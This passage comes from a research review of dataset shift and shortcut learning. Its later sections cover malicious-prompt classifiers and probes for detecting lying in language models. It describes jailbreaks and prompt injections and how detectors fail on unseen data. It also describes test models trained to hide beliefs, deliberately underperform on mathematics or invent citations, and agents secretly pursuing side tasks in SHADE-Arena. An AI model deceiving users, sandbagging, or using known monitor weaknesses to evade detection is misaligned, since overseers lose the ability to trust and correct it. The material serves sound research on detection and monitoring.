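The researchers then added an artificial shortcut to the records, a copy of the label with some of its values flipped. In one test, the copy was wrong for 0, 10 and 20 per cent of patients in the three training regions and for 90 per cent in the South. ERM's AUC fell from 0.88 to 0.31, so it usually ranked patients who survived above patients who died. The best of the other methods reached only 0.40. When the copy was wrong for 20, 30 and 40 per cent of training patients, ERM scored 0.69 and the best alternative 0.73. The other methods improved significantly on ERM only when the shortcut was extreme, and even then they scored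 far below a model that never received it.

Choosing settings on a different source made more difference than the choice of training method. The researchers set aside a validation source in which the copy was wrong half the time, which made it useless for prediction. Under the most extreme shortcut, choosing settings on this source raised ERM's AUC from 0.31 to 0.68 and IRM's from 0.35 to 0.73. A hospital group with one unusual site might do better to keep it for validation than to add it to the training data.

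### Pretraining and data augmentation

A larger comparison supports DomainBed's conclusion, though it leaves out DANN and CORAL, two of the main methods. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, tested 26 algorithms on 168 pairs of training and test data. They built 165 pairs by controlling attributes such as colour and size, so that an attribute was correlated with the label in training, very unevenly distributed, or missing some of its values. Some pairs combined several of these shifts. The other three pairs were real datasets of wildlife, satellite and tissue images. The algorithms included IRM and CausIRL, which, like DANN and CORAL, penalises differences between feature distributions.

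The table shows average accuracy in per cent for some of the networks. All are versions of ResNet-18.

| Training | Controlled datasets | Real datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, without pretraining | 62.4 | 53.9 |
| Ordinary, pretrained | 81.5 | 61.6 |
| IRM, pretrained | 80.3 | 57.9 |
| Group DRO, pretrained | 81.2 | 64.4 |
| CausIRL, pretrained (two versions) | 80.8 / 82.0 | 65.9 / 68.1 |
| Automatic augmentation, pretrained | 85.9 | 70.3 |

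Pretraining made the largest difference on the controlled datasets, and augmentation gave the best results on both the controlled and the real datasets. CausIRL's scores on the real datasets are some evidence for matching features. IRM's low score on the controlled datasets is weak evidence against IRM, because the method relies on comparing several training distributions and each of those tests had only one.

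Augmentation can serve the same purpose as the penalties. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz describe it as removing features, since a network trained on randomly altered images learns to ignore whatever the alterations change. Randomly recolouring the digits in Colored MNIST would remove the shortcut completely. But this works because the researcher already knows that colour is the problem, so Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not allow augmentation on that dataset.

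Removing information about the source can make pretrained networks less accurate. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions from across the web. Its pretraining data probably included the picture styles that the usual benchmarks hold out, so the researchers first made it partly "forget" several styles. They then fine-tuned it on ImageNet and tested it on 33 other datasets. Average accuracy was 45.5 per cent before fine-tuning, 43.6 after ordinary fine-tuning and 42.5 after fine-tuning with DANN. When they added captioned images to the training data, ordinary fine-tuning reached 49.0 and DANN 47.5. DANN also did worse than ordinary fine-tuning when applied to the original CLIP, which had not been made to forget any styles.

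They argue that making all the features independent of the source erases distinctions that the model learned in pretraining and still needs. They designed an alternative that keeps this information in most of the network. One output layer learns to recognise the style of a picture, and a penalty discourages the layer that classifies the object from using the same information. This raised the average to 52.1 per cent. The method also used 4,096 synthetic images in 512 styles, but training on the styles without the penalty gave only 49.1, so the extra images can't account for most of the gain. DANN's deficit is only about a point, and the experiments used one fairly small version of CLIP.

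### Tests in which the correlation reverses

Supporters of these methods can reply that the usual benchmarks seldom contain the problem the methods are meant to solve. Li, Wu and colleagues distinguish correlation shift, where the link between an attribute and the label changes, from diversity shift, where the style of the data changes but its meaning does not. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that in all their datasets except Colored MNIST, the source probably carries no information about how images relate to labels. A penalty on shortcuts has little to remove from such data. Salaudeen and colleagues later found that shortcuts often still work on the test sources of leading benchmarks.

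*Spawrious* is a harder test made up of about 152,000 generated photographs of four dog breeds against six backgrounds. In its simpler version, each breed has its own usual background, which appears in 97 per cent of its pictures in one training source and 87 per cent in the other. The rest show a background common to all breeds. In the test pictures, every breed appears against a background it never had in training. A second version links pairs of breeds to pairs of backgrounds and swaps these links in the test pictures. All the methods scored 98 to 99 per cent on new pictures from the training sources. The table gives their average accuracy on the test pictures, with settings chosen on the training sources.

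| Method | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.1 | 70.2 |
| IRM | 60.6 | 71.9 |
| Group DRO | 63.5 | 72.6 |
| CORAL | 70.8 | 77.5 |
| CausIRL | 70.5 | 77.2 |
| MMD-AAE | 71.9 | 70.2 |

CORAL's advantage of more than seven points over ERM is far larger than any method's average gain in DomainBed, and it did not require an oracle. In the simpler version, the shared background makes up 3 per cent of one source and 13 per cent of the other. Background therefore helps identify the source, unlike colour in Colored MNIST, so CORAL's objective favours removing it. This can't be the whole explanation, because CORAL also gained 12 points with ResNet-50 in one of the paired tests, where every background was equally common in both sources.

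The other methods gave less consistent results. IRM did worse than ERM with ResNet-18 and slightly better with the larger ResNet-50. MMD-AAE, which combines distribution matching with adversarial training, had the best score with ResNet-18 but no advantage over ERM with ResNet-50. A developer who changes to a larger network would therefore have to repeat the comparison.

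## Classifiers of malicious prompts tested on unseen datasets

Most of the evidence on these training methods comes from images and hospital records, but dataset shift also affects the text filters used with language models. These filters label each prompt malicious or benign before the model answers it. "Malicious" usually covers requests for harmful content, jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety rules), prompt injections (instructions meant to hijack a model, often placed in an email or document it is processing) and attempts to extract secrets such as a password.

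Developers usually train these classifiers on merged public datasets, many of which contain only attacks or only harmless text. The benign examples may be office emails, while the malicious ones come from a jailbreak collection. A classifier can then do well by recognising which dataset a prompt came from. As with other single-label sources, resampling can't remove the link between dataset and label.

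### Cross-validation compared with held-out datasets

*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a workshop paper by an author at the security company Zenity, measures how much cross-validation overstates the performance of malicious-prompt classifiers. It uses 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts, 47 per cent of them malicious. For testing, Fomin merged one very small dataset into a similar one, leaving 17, of which six were entirely malicious, five entirely benign and six mixed.

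The main classifier was a linear probe on the final layer of Llama-3.1-8B. It had an AUC of 0.996 in cross-validation and 0.912 in leave-one-source-out testing. Probes on three other language models also did worse on held-out datasets.

| Language model | AUC, cross-validation | AUC, leave-one-source-out | Reported gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
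| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

The two AUCs for Qwen-3.5-2B differ by 16.9 points. Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model, reached an AUC of 0.910 in leave-one-source-out testing, so size alone did not solve the problem.

These AUCs pool the scores of 17 separately trained classifiers, and the best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, depending on the held-out dataset. Part of the gap may therefore arise because the classifiers score on different scales, even where they rank the prompts within a dataset well. The accuracies for individual datasets avoid this problem, though they depend on the fixed threshold of 0.5. Six datasets had official test sets, so a probe trained on the same dataset can be compared with one trained without it. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

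| Dataset | Contents | Dataset in training | Dataset held out | Gap, points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | mixed | 94.5 | 69.1 | 25.4 |
| Mosscap | attempts to extract a password | 99.5 | 79.4 | 20.1 |
| Qualifire | mixed | 95.8 | 77.8 | 18.0 |
| Enron | benign emails | 99.2 | 82.6 | 16.6 |
| Deepset | mixed | 80.2 | 77.7 | 2.5 |
| SafeGuard | mixed | 97.9 | 96.7 | 1.2 |

On five of the six datasets, the probe trained on that dataset scored over 94 per cent, so hard examples can't explain the large gaps. Deepset's test set has only 116 prompts, so its gap could be due to chance. A filter trained without the Enron emails wrongly flagged 17 per cent of them.

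It is hard to predict which unseen datasets a classifier will perform poorly on. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist of harmful requests, but when each was held out, the Llama probe detected 90.8 per cent of AdvBench and 42.8 per cent of HarmBench. The same probe detected 98.9 per cent of InjecAgent, a set of prompt injections in the output of software tools, while the probe on Qwen-3.5-2B detected none.

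### Datasets with both labels

The gap averaged 12.5 points on five of the six mixed datasets, ranging from 3.4 to 22.2. Fomin left out the sixth, BIPIA, because 95.3 per cent of its prompts are malicious. Recognising a mixed dataset doesn't reveal which of its prompts are malicious, so this gap suggests that single-label datasets aren't the whole problem.

The paper reports a gap of 41.1 points with BIPIA included. This is hard to reconcile with its main results, in which accuracy on the six held-out datasets, weighted by size, is 74.1 per cent. Even with a perfect cross-validation score, the gap would be only 25.9 points, so the figure without BIPIA is safer to use.

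A classifier can still learn patterns specific to a mixed dataset, for example if the attacks and the harmless prompts have different formats. The definition of "malicious" may also differ between datasets. Fomin tested a prompt-injection detector from the company ProtectAI, which caught every attempt to extract a password but none of the plain requests for harmful content. Fomin counts those requests as malicious, but they are not prompt injections, so the detector may have been working as intended.

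### The retention score

To find out what the classifiers had learned, Fomin used a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts a language model's activations into a long list of features, most of them zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept, such as role-play. A linear classifier gives every feature a weight, and the retention score measures how much of that weight survives when one dataset is missing from training. If w is a feature's weight with all the datasets and w₋ᵢ its weight without dataset i, then

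r = minimum over i of (w₋ᵢ / w).

Suppose a feature has a weight of 2.0 with all the data, 1.9 without dataset A, 1.8 without B and 0.1 without C. The ratios to the full weight are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.05, so the retention score is 0.05, the lowest of the three. Nearly all of the feature's weight comes from dataset C. If its weight without C had been 1.7, the score would have been 0.85.

Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its score is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 (28 per cent) were shortcuts for Llama-3.1-8B, and 44 per cent were for Gemma-3-27B. The share depends heavily on the cut-off, and for Llama it rises from 14 per cent at 0.3 to 56 per cent at 0.7. Six of Llama's 14 shortcuts were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so simply comparing how often they were active would have made them look useful.

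A low score doesn't prove that a feature is a shortcut in the usual sense. If C is the only dataset with a certain kind of attack, a feature that correctly detects that attack will also lose its weight when C is left out. However, the features with high scores separated malicious from benign prompts better on average, which is some evidence that the score identifies the more useful ones.

### Overlap between source and safety signals

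The activations contain plenty of information about which dataset a prompt came from. A classifier trained to identify the dataset was correct for 96.6 per cent of prompts using the autoencoder's features and 89.1 per cent using the raw activations, compared with 5.6 per cent for guessing among 18 datasets.

If this information were separate from the information about safety, one could remove it without harm. Fomin tested this in three steps:

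1. Find the 16 directions in the 4,096-dimensional activations that best distinguish the datasets.
2. Remove the part of every activation that lies along those directions.
3. Train the safety classifier on what is left and repeat the leave-one-source-out test.

Removing the 16 directions lowered accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions changed it by an average of only 0.02 points. Accuracy changed much more on individual datasets, rising by 21.4 points on LLMail, a set of malicious emails, and falling by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. The 16 directions also contained 9.2 per cent of the safety classifier's weight, compared with 0.4 per cent expected by chance.

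This suggests that the two kinds of information overlap, although Fomin does not regard it as proof that they are causally entangled. Some overlap is unavoidable because some of the datasets contain only attacks and others only harmless text. A direction that measured malice would therefore also help to tell the datasets apart, and the procedure would remove it.

### Seven attempts to close the gap

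Fomin tried seven remedies, six on Llama-3.1-8B and the last one in the table on Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | Change in leave-one-source-out accuracy, points |
|---|---|
| Domain-adversarial training (DANN) | +0.4 |
| Removing the 16 source directions | −1.75 |
| Weighting datasets by 1/size | −1.0 |
| Weighting datasets by 1/√size | −0.5 |
| Balancing the categories of attack | −0.8 |
| Balancing malicious and benign examples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
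| Setting the shortcut features to zero | +0.7 |

None came close to closing the gap. DANN's results varied between runs, and Fomin does not rule out that better settings exist.

The weighting methods unsurprisingly fail, because reweighting existing prompts cannot add the missing benign prompts in AdvBench's style. DANN also performs poorly, as it usually does when prevalence differs between datasets, and here the share of malicious prompts ranges from 0 to 100 per cent.

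Fomin also cautions that the study does not show that shortcuts cause the gap. Removing the 14 shortcut features from the Llama classifier only lowered its mean AUC on the mixed datasets from 0.867 to 0.866. Other features may have carried the same information about the source, or the shortcuts may not have mattered much.

Another explanation is that a classifier does badly on a new dataset because it has never seen similar attacks. In a further test, Fomin held out whole categories of attack. Accuracy on harmful requests was 71.1 per cent when only AdvBench or only HarmBench was missing from training and 44.6 per cent when both were, so having one similar dataset in training helped a lot. But accuracy on LLMail rose by 9.9 points when the other two datasets of injected instructions were also missing, so training on related data can also lower accuracy.

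### Training on one safety dataset and testing on another

Probes trained on a single pair of datasets do even worse. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) trained probes to separate one dataset of malicious prompts from Alpaca, a set of harmless instructions. The probes were at least 98.8 per cent accurate on new examples from the same two datasets, but they caught between 0 and 43 per cent of the malicious prompts in HarmBench and AdvBench, depending on the language model and the training data.

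Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of malicious prompts with something innocent while keeping their grammar and length. Probes trained on the original prompts flagged 63 to 92 per cent of these harmless versions. When GPT-4o also rephrased the harmless versions, the probes flagged at most 17 per cent. This drop is more direct evidence of a shortcut than Fomin's feature weights, because the phrasing changed while the prompts stayed harmless. However, it applies to an extreme case, since the training data had few harmless prompts phrased like the malicious ones.

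More varied training data may not be enough. Wang and colleagues trained probes for Llama-3.1-8B on two training sets, and those trained on the better set caught 29 per cent of HarmBench and 42 per cent of AdvBench. Fomin's probe, trained on 15 datasets that included neither of these, caught 44.6 per cent, which is not much higher. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different classifiers and benign data.

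Performance can drop less on unseen datasets when training changes how the language model processes a prompt, which training a probe does not do. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (Islam, Alam and Surdeanu, 2026) trained small add-on modules for a frozen Llama-3.1-8B to detect unsafe prompts, using one of three datasets at a time. The table gives F1 in per cent.

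| Trained on | Tested on Aegis 2.0 | Tested on WildGuardMix | Tested on ToxicChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | **88.0** | 82.9 | 70.4 |
| WildGuardMix | 82.3 | **88.9** | 69.3 |
| ToxicChat | 79.4 | 73.8 | **83.7** |

All scores in a column come from the same test set, so differences in difficulty between test sets don't affect the comparison. In every column, the filter trained on that column's dataset did best, by 6 to 15 points. Comparing scores across test sets is less reliable. In *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, a classifier trained on WildGuardMix scored 86.3 on that dataset, 64.9 on ToxicChat and 97.6 on HarmBench. HarmBench may be easier for the classifier, so the higher score does not mean that it worked better on unfamiliar data.

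The choice of test set can also change which method looks best. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, trained several detectors on 694 prompts from three datasets. The AUC of RoBERTa, a small language model, fell from 0.982 in-distribution to 0.868 on a mixture of HarmBench and Alpaca. At a false positive rate of 5 per cent, the share of attacks it caught fell further, from 96 to 58 per cent. The AUC of a classifier based only on word frequencies fell from 0.896 to 0.673 on the same mixture. But on a test whose benign prompts deliberately contained suspicious wording, its AUC was 0.923 and it had the best balance of errors of any detector. Akinrele and Gowda suspect that the attacks in that test contain telltale words.

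Gains from new methods can be small next to these differences. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) compares a new detector with an existing one on 12 combinations of training and test datasets. The new detector was more accurate on eight, but its average advantage was only 1.59 points.

Attention Tracker, a detector that needs little training, looks for prompt injections by measuring whether a language model's attention moves from the user's instructions to the material it is processing. Its developers claimed that it works across datasets without retraining. But Kawasaki and Lee (2026), in *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection*, found that for most models Attention Tracker did little better than chance on AgentDojo, which tests models that use software tools. They used only 51 AgentDojo examples, so the individual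 scores are imprecise.

Kawasaki and Lee also dealt with a single-label dataset by adding examples with the missing label. LLMail contains only attacks, so they had a language model rewrite 272 of its emails without the injected instruction. Each attack then had a benign counterpart with nearly the same content, so a classifier could no longer infer the label by recognising the dataset. It might instead learn to recognise the rewriting model's style.

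*Defusing Explosive Prompts* (2026) describes a detector that did transfer well. After training on Enron emails, it had an AUC of at least 0.9996 on other collections of emails and web text. The researchers cut every text to 100 words and used the same procedure to insert attacks into all the collections, so only the surrounding text was new. Even then, a threshold set for a false positive rate of 5 per cent gave actual rates from 3.6 to 8.5 per cent.

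The shift was much larger in the PAN 2026 shared task, where XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, fell from 0.834 in validation to 0.448 on the test. These scores are macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two labels. The task differed slightly from classifying prompts, because the classifier judged a user's request together with a model's written reasoning. According to *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*, the training examples were in one language and 8,000 to 12,000 characters long, while the test examples averaged 424 characters and covered more than 15 languages.

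*Writerslogic at PAN 2026* gives both validation and test scores for four methods. The two with the highest validation scores, XLM-RoBERTa and a word-frequency classifier, also had the highest test scores, which doesn't support the paper's claim that methods with higher validation scores did worse on the test. All four scored 0.14 to 0.39 lower on the test than in validation, so validation scores were a poor guide to how well any of them would do.

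The entry's final system scored 0.66 and the winning team's 0.75. The final system relied mainly on asking existing language models whether a request was harmful and on searching the reasoning for refusals in 22 languages. This avoids learning patterns specific to a training set, but the result can depend on the wording of the question. When Fomin asked Llama-3.1-8B to judge prompts, the share of injected instructions it caught ranged from 11 to 93 per cent across four wordings. With the wording that caught 93 per cent, it also flagged 19 per cent of benign prompts.

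## Probes for deception and for recognising a test

Whether a language model is lying, or has recognised a test, depends on its internal state, so people can't label examples from the text alone, as they usually can with malicious prompts. The same sentence can be a lie from one model and honest from another. Researchers therefore have to create the labels, usually by instructing the model to lie in half the examples, or by using benchmark questions for one class and ordinary chat for the other. The label is then correlated with a visible difference in the input, as it is when each dataset has only one label, and a probe may learn that difference instead of the property it is supposed to measure.

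### Probes trained on instructions to lie

Many deception probes follow a recipe that Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors published in 2025:

1. Take a short factual statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth".
2. Present it as the model's reply after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person, and again after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Record the activations for the statement without its last five tokens (words or parts of words), so that it breaks off before it becomes true or false.
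4. Train a logistic regression to tell which instruction came first.

The statement is the same in both cases, so the probe can't use its content. But it can use any effect the instruction has on the activations, and the training data contains no examples of the model deciding to lie.

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, tested such probes on ten datasets of replies that Gemma 2 9B had written itself. The standard probe had an average AUC of 0.689. On nine of the ten datasets, a probe trained on part of the same dataset reached at least 0.993, so the activations contained information that separated the two classes. The standard probe's lowest AUC was 0.374, on questions from MASK, a benchmark that puts models under pressure to lie, where it scored honest replies as more deceptive than lies more often than the reverse.

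To find out what makes a probe transfer well, they trained 2,000 probes with different instructions, training facts, layers and selections of tokens. An analysis of variance then measured how much each factor mattered. If aᵢ is the AUC of probe i, ā the overall mean, and āⱼ the mean of the nⱼ probes that share option j, the factor's share of the variance is

Σⱼ nⱼ(āⱼ − ā)² / Σᵢ (aᵢ − ā)².

The instructions accounted for 70.6 per cent, the layer for 2.7, the training facts for 2.5 and the tokens for 0.6. The instructions accounted for 71.0 per cent when the researchers repeated the analysis on Llama 3.3 70B.

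Natarajan and colleagues infer that the probes detect an intention to deceive rather than the content of a statement. The result is consistent with that inference, but it would be the same if each probe had learned some other effect of its particular instruction. The shares also depend on how widely the researchers varied each factor. The instructions covered many kinds of behaviour, whereas the training facts were all short statements.

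### One probe or several

Natarajan and colleagues argue for using several narrow probes, each matched to one kind of deception. They wrote instructions for 16 kinds, including bluffing, evasion and concealment. The best single probe, chosen on 150 validation examples from three of the datasets, raised the average AUC from 0.689 to 0.721. Choosing the best narrow probe separately for each dataset gave an average of 0.797.

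The second figure is too optimistic because the researchers chose each probe by its score on the test data. As a check, they chose a probe on one half of a dataset and tested it on the other. The chosen probe was again the best of the 16 in 45 per cent of cases, compared with 6 per cent by chance, so most of the advantage is probably real. However, choosing a probe this way requires labelled examples from the target dataset, so it is a form of domain adaptation.

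A developer without such examples would have to choose a probe based on the kind of deception they expect. To test this approach, the researchers generated a dataset for each of the 16 kinds. The matching probe beat the standard one on 12 of the datasets and ranked among the best three on eight, compared with the three expected by chance. Knowing the kind of deception therefore helps, but another probe often detects it better. The 16 probes also overlap a great deal. The scores of six of them, including those for evasion, exaggeration and forgery, had an average correlation of 0.85.

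The largest gain was on the MASK questions, where a probe trained on instructions about lying under pressure raised the AUC from 0.374 to 0.697. Reversing the standard probe's scores would have given 0.626, so much of the gain came from getting the direction right. In one example, the model played a Boeing spokesperson instructed to protect the company, and the standard probe flagged its truthful answer about the 737 MAX as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the probe may respond to a conflict between the answer and the role, which would lead it to flag honest answers whenever the role calls for a lie.

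In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) found similar reversals with Gemma 3, a newer generation of the same model family. The table gives the AUC of probes for the 27-billion-parameter version. The three datasets are deliberately false answers to factual questions, deception in role-play, and examples from MASK.

| Trained on | Tested on factual questions | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
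|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An AUC of 0.15 is far below the 0.5 expected by chance, so the feature that separates lies from honest answers to factual questions must also differ between the two classes in MASK, but in the opposite direction. A probe that responded only to lying would not show this reversal. Retraining the probes at the layer that worked best for the target dataset did not improve the average.

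Kumar also rejects the idea that deception corresponds to a single direction in the activations. A probe limited to the direction of greatest variance had an AUC of 0.61 to 0.80, depending on the model's size. This is weak evidence, because every linear probe scores examples along a single direction, and linear probes that used the full activations reached at least 0.998 on the same data. The probes' failures across datasets are better evidence against a single direction for all kinds of deception.

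### Changes of style

Kumar then had the models answer in eight styles, including pirate talk, slang and sarcasm, with 200 honest and 200 deceptive examples in each. The probes were trained on data from the factual questions, which had no particular style. Their average AUC across the styles was 0.652 for the smallest model, 0.759 for the next and 0.609 for the third. For the largest it was 0.485, slightly worse than guessing.

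Adding examples in four of the styles to the training data improved detection in the other four. Kumar concludes that the failure comes from narrow training data, not from how large models represent deception. But the second experiment also used a different layer of the 27-billion-parameter model, so each change needs to be tested separately.

| Training data | Layer | Average AUC on the four unseen styles |
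|---|---|---|
| Neutral style | 27 | 0.485 |
| Neutral style | 34 | 0.921 |
| Neutral style and four others | 34 | 0.983 |

Most of the recovery came with the change of layer. The added styles raised the AUC from 0.921 to 0.983, removing almost four fifths of the remaining ranking errors. The 4-billion-parameter model improved by about the same amount, from 0.916 to 0.979. Sarcasm remained the hardest unseen style for both models, with an AUC of about 0.93.

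In every style, the deceptive examples still came with an instruction to lie. In 29 to 41 per cent of the "deceptive" answers to factual questions, the model had answered correctly despite that instruction, or at least had not clearly lied. The probes detected these answers as easily as the real lies, with AUCs of 0.998 or more for both. The probes therefore respond to the instruction, or perhaps to an intention to follow it, and would flag some true answers. Testing on new styles can't reveal this, just as testing at another hospital would probably not have revealed the collapsed-lung model's reliance on chest tubes.

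Kumar did rule out one other explanation, that the probes were detecting the model's uncertainty about its next word, which lying might increase. The correlation between uncertainty and the probes' scores never exceeded 0.454 in size, and removing the part of the scores that uncertainty could explain lowered the AUC by at most 0.004.

### Test models with verified beliefs

Researchers also test probes on models fine-tuned to keep a secret. The prompt contains no instruction to lie, so a probe can't succeed by detecting one. But such a model may not be lying. If fine-tuning makes a model say that the sky is green, the model may have come to believe it, or may have learned the sentence as a reflex. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) reviewed seven families of these test models in *Did you lie?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs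 they were supposed to be hiding.

The researchers made 13 new test models from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One type treats the user as female but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly on mathematics questions in English, and a third invents citations when asked about AI safety. To make each model, the researchers wrote an instruction describing the behaviour, collected the original model's answers under that instruction, and had another language model edit the answers for consistency. They then fine-tuned the original model on the edited answers without the instruction.

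These models reason in text before they reply, and Cooney and colleagues kept only lies where the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They also tested some of the models on tasks unlike those in training. To translate "I went to the bakery" into French, for example, a model has to choose between masculine and feminine forms. On such tasks, the gender models acted on the intended belief 60 per cent of the time for Qwen 3.5 and 78 per cent for Qwen 3.6. Even a perfect model would not reach 100 per cent, because some tasks have good answers that don't reveal a gender. On 94 per cent of new problems, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming.

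For the honest class, the researchers asked questions of the same form about secrets the model didn't have, such as whether it knew the user's age, so the format did not reveal the label. They tested the standard probe and a Did-You-Lie probe, which uses the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer when asked whether it has just lied. A third detector used the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 unrelated questions. For comparison, they also tested all three on prompted lies, using 64 different instructions to lie and 64 to be honest. The table gives medians. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest replies classified as honest.

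| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, fine-tuned models | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The standard probe failed partly because its threshold was badly placed. If the scores of lies and honest replies followed normal distributions with equal spread, an AUC of 0.75 would allow a balanced accuracy of about 0.68, but the probe reached only 0.52. Cooney and colleagues had set its threshold so that it flagged 1 per cent of replies to ordinary instructions, and questions about secrets evidently produce different scores. The earlier study by Goldowsky-Dill and co-authors also had a threshold problem. When Cooney and colleagues corrected its calibration code, the share of deceptive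 replies caught at a false positive rate of 1 per cent fell from at least 96 per cent to 73.2 per cent.

The two probes also failed for different reasons. The researchers repeated the gender test on the original model, instructing it to keep the secret. The standard probe's balanced accuracy was still near chance, so it had trouble with this kind of lie. The Did-You-Lie probe scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning the model caused that probe's decline. Testing only the fine-tuned models would not have separated the effect of the kind of lie from the effect of fine-tuning.

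A language model that read the reasoning did much better, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the comparison favours it because the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that showing a test model believes the opposite of what it says already requires a way to detect the lie. The test set therefore omits lies that no available method can detect.

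Detectors were generally better at catching prompted lies in more capable models. Across 31 open models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, the rank correlation between a general measure of capability and balanced accuracy was 0.41 to 0.71, depending on the detector. The fine-tuned test models were all the same size, so it is unknown whether this also holds for lies learned in training.

### The construction of FIBS

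If narrow training data are to blame, a larger and more varied collection should help. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at the research organisation FAR.AI and released in October 2026. FIBS (Falsehoods in Broad Settings) contains 163,016 transcripts in 28 families, each with its own topic or format. The researchers avoid the question of intent by labelling falsehoods that contradict something earlier in the transcript or, in some cases, a well-known fact. In one family, for instance, the assistant works out that a piece of code prints 7, but the user presses it until it agrees that the code prints 9. These labels are the same for any competent model, so researchers can reuse the data to train probes for different models.

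Nineteen of the families, with 76 per cent of the transcripts, take an existing conversation and add a question about it, such as "Did you answer accurately?" The label depends on whether the reply to this question is true.

| First answer | Reply to the question | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | Yes | true |
| Honest | No | false |
| Deceptive | Yes | false |
| Deceptive | No | true |

The four combinations appear in equal numbers, so neither the honesty of the first answer nor the word "yes" predicts the label by itself, and the probe has to combine them. An instruction to lie in the first exchange also no longer predicts the label, because half the replies that follow are true. Of the replies to added questions, 39,250 use fixed wording that appears under both labels.

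Another 18 per cent of the transcripts come from situations in which models lie more readily, such as negotiations, social deduction games and pressure from a user. The rest cover special cases, including false reports of what a software tool returned. The selection had four main stages:

1. Language models checked the labels, which reduced an initial pool of 455,899 transcripts to 208,145.
2. Within each family, the researchers grouped transcripts by number of messages and by length of the final reply. They removed examples of the more common label until the share of falsehoods in each group was within 6 percentage points of the share in the family, or in the relevant part of it.
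3. They drew equal numbers from every combination of honest and deceptive exchanges available in a family, up to 8,000 transcripts.
4. They checked the balance of lengths again and removed more examples where needed.

The final collection has 81,508 transcripts with each label. The subsampling targets several possible shortcuts at once, but it can remove only the ones the researchers thought of. Length and number of messages are controlled, for example, but Gemma 3 27B and a modified version of it wrote 47 per cent of all the final replies and most of the false ones produced under hidden instructions. A probe might learn to recognise that model's style. Five families have only two of the four combinations, and in two of those families the honesty of the first exchange fully predicts the label.

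To estimate label noise, Hollinsworth and colleagues had Claude Fable 5 judge a random sample from each family using detailed rules. It disagreed with 0.74 per cent of the labels after weighting by family size (95 per cent interval 0.57 to 0.99). This rate is low, but Claude Fable 5 may share errors with the models that filtered the labels.

### More examples or more variety

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on samples of different sizes and tested them on SHADE-Arena, a benchmark in which some agents secretly pursue a second task. Transfer improved with training size and had not clearly levelled off at the full training set of 152,980 transcripts. The table gives the gain in AUC from the last increase in training size, from about 39,000 transcripts to the full set.

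| Probe | Qwen3.5-397B | Kimi K3 | Nemotron-3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Small neural network | 0.006 | 0.175 | 0.005 |
| Attention across tokens and layers | 0.010 | 0.026 | 0.004 |
| Means and covariances across tokens | 0.007 | 0.002 | 0.0005 |

Nine of the 12 gains were clearly above zero, but most were small given that they took almost four times as much data. The exception, a gain of 0.175, may reflect an unlucky sample. For Kimi K3 and Nemotron-3 Ultra, each probe at the smaller size came from a single random draw, whereas the figures for Qwen are averages over ten draws.

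Increasing the size of each sample did not change the number of families, so these results concern quantity alone. A separate experiment kept the number of transcripts fixed and varied the number of families from one to 28, with ten random orderings of the families and 640 probes in total on Qwen3.5-397B. Of 108 comparisons, 16 showed a clear gain from more families and one showed a clear loss. Fifteen of the gains occurred with 6,000 training transcripts, and nine of those were gains of 0.016 to 0.049 in AUC over a single family. With 15,000 transcripts, the number of families changed the average AUC by at most 0.015, and with 39,000 by at most 0.005. With 3,000, the results varied too much to compare.

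The number of transcripts therefore mattered more than the number of families in this collection, though variety may still matter in general. Most of the families use the same method of adding a question, and the test also put a yes-or-no question to the model after each of the agent's actions, so even a few families may have contained the variation that mattered. The larger samples had to use at least 14 families because no single family is big enough to fill them, so nobody knows how a probe would do with 39,000 transcripts from one family.

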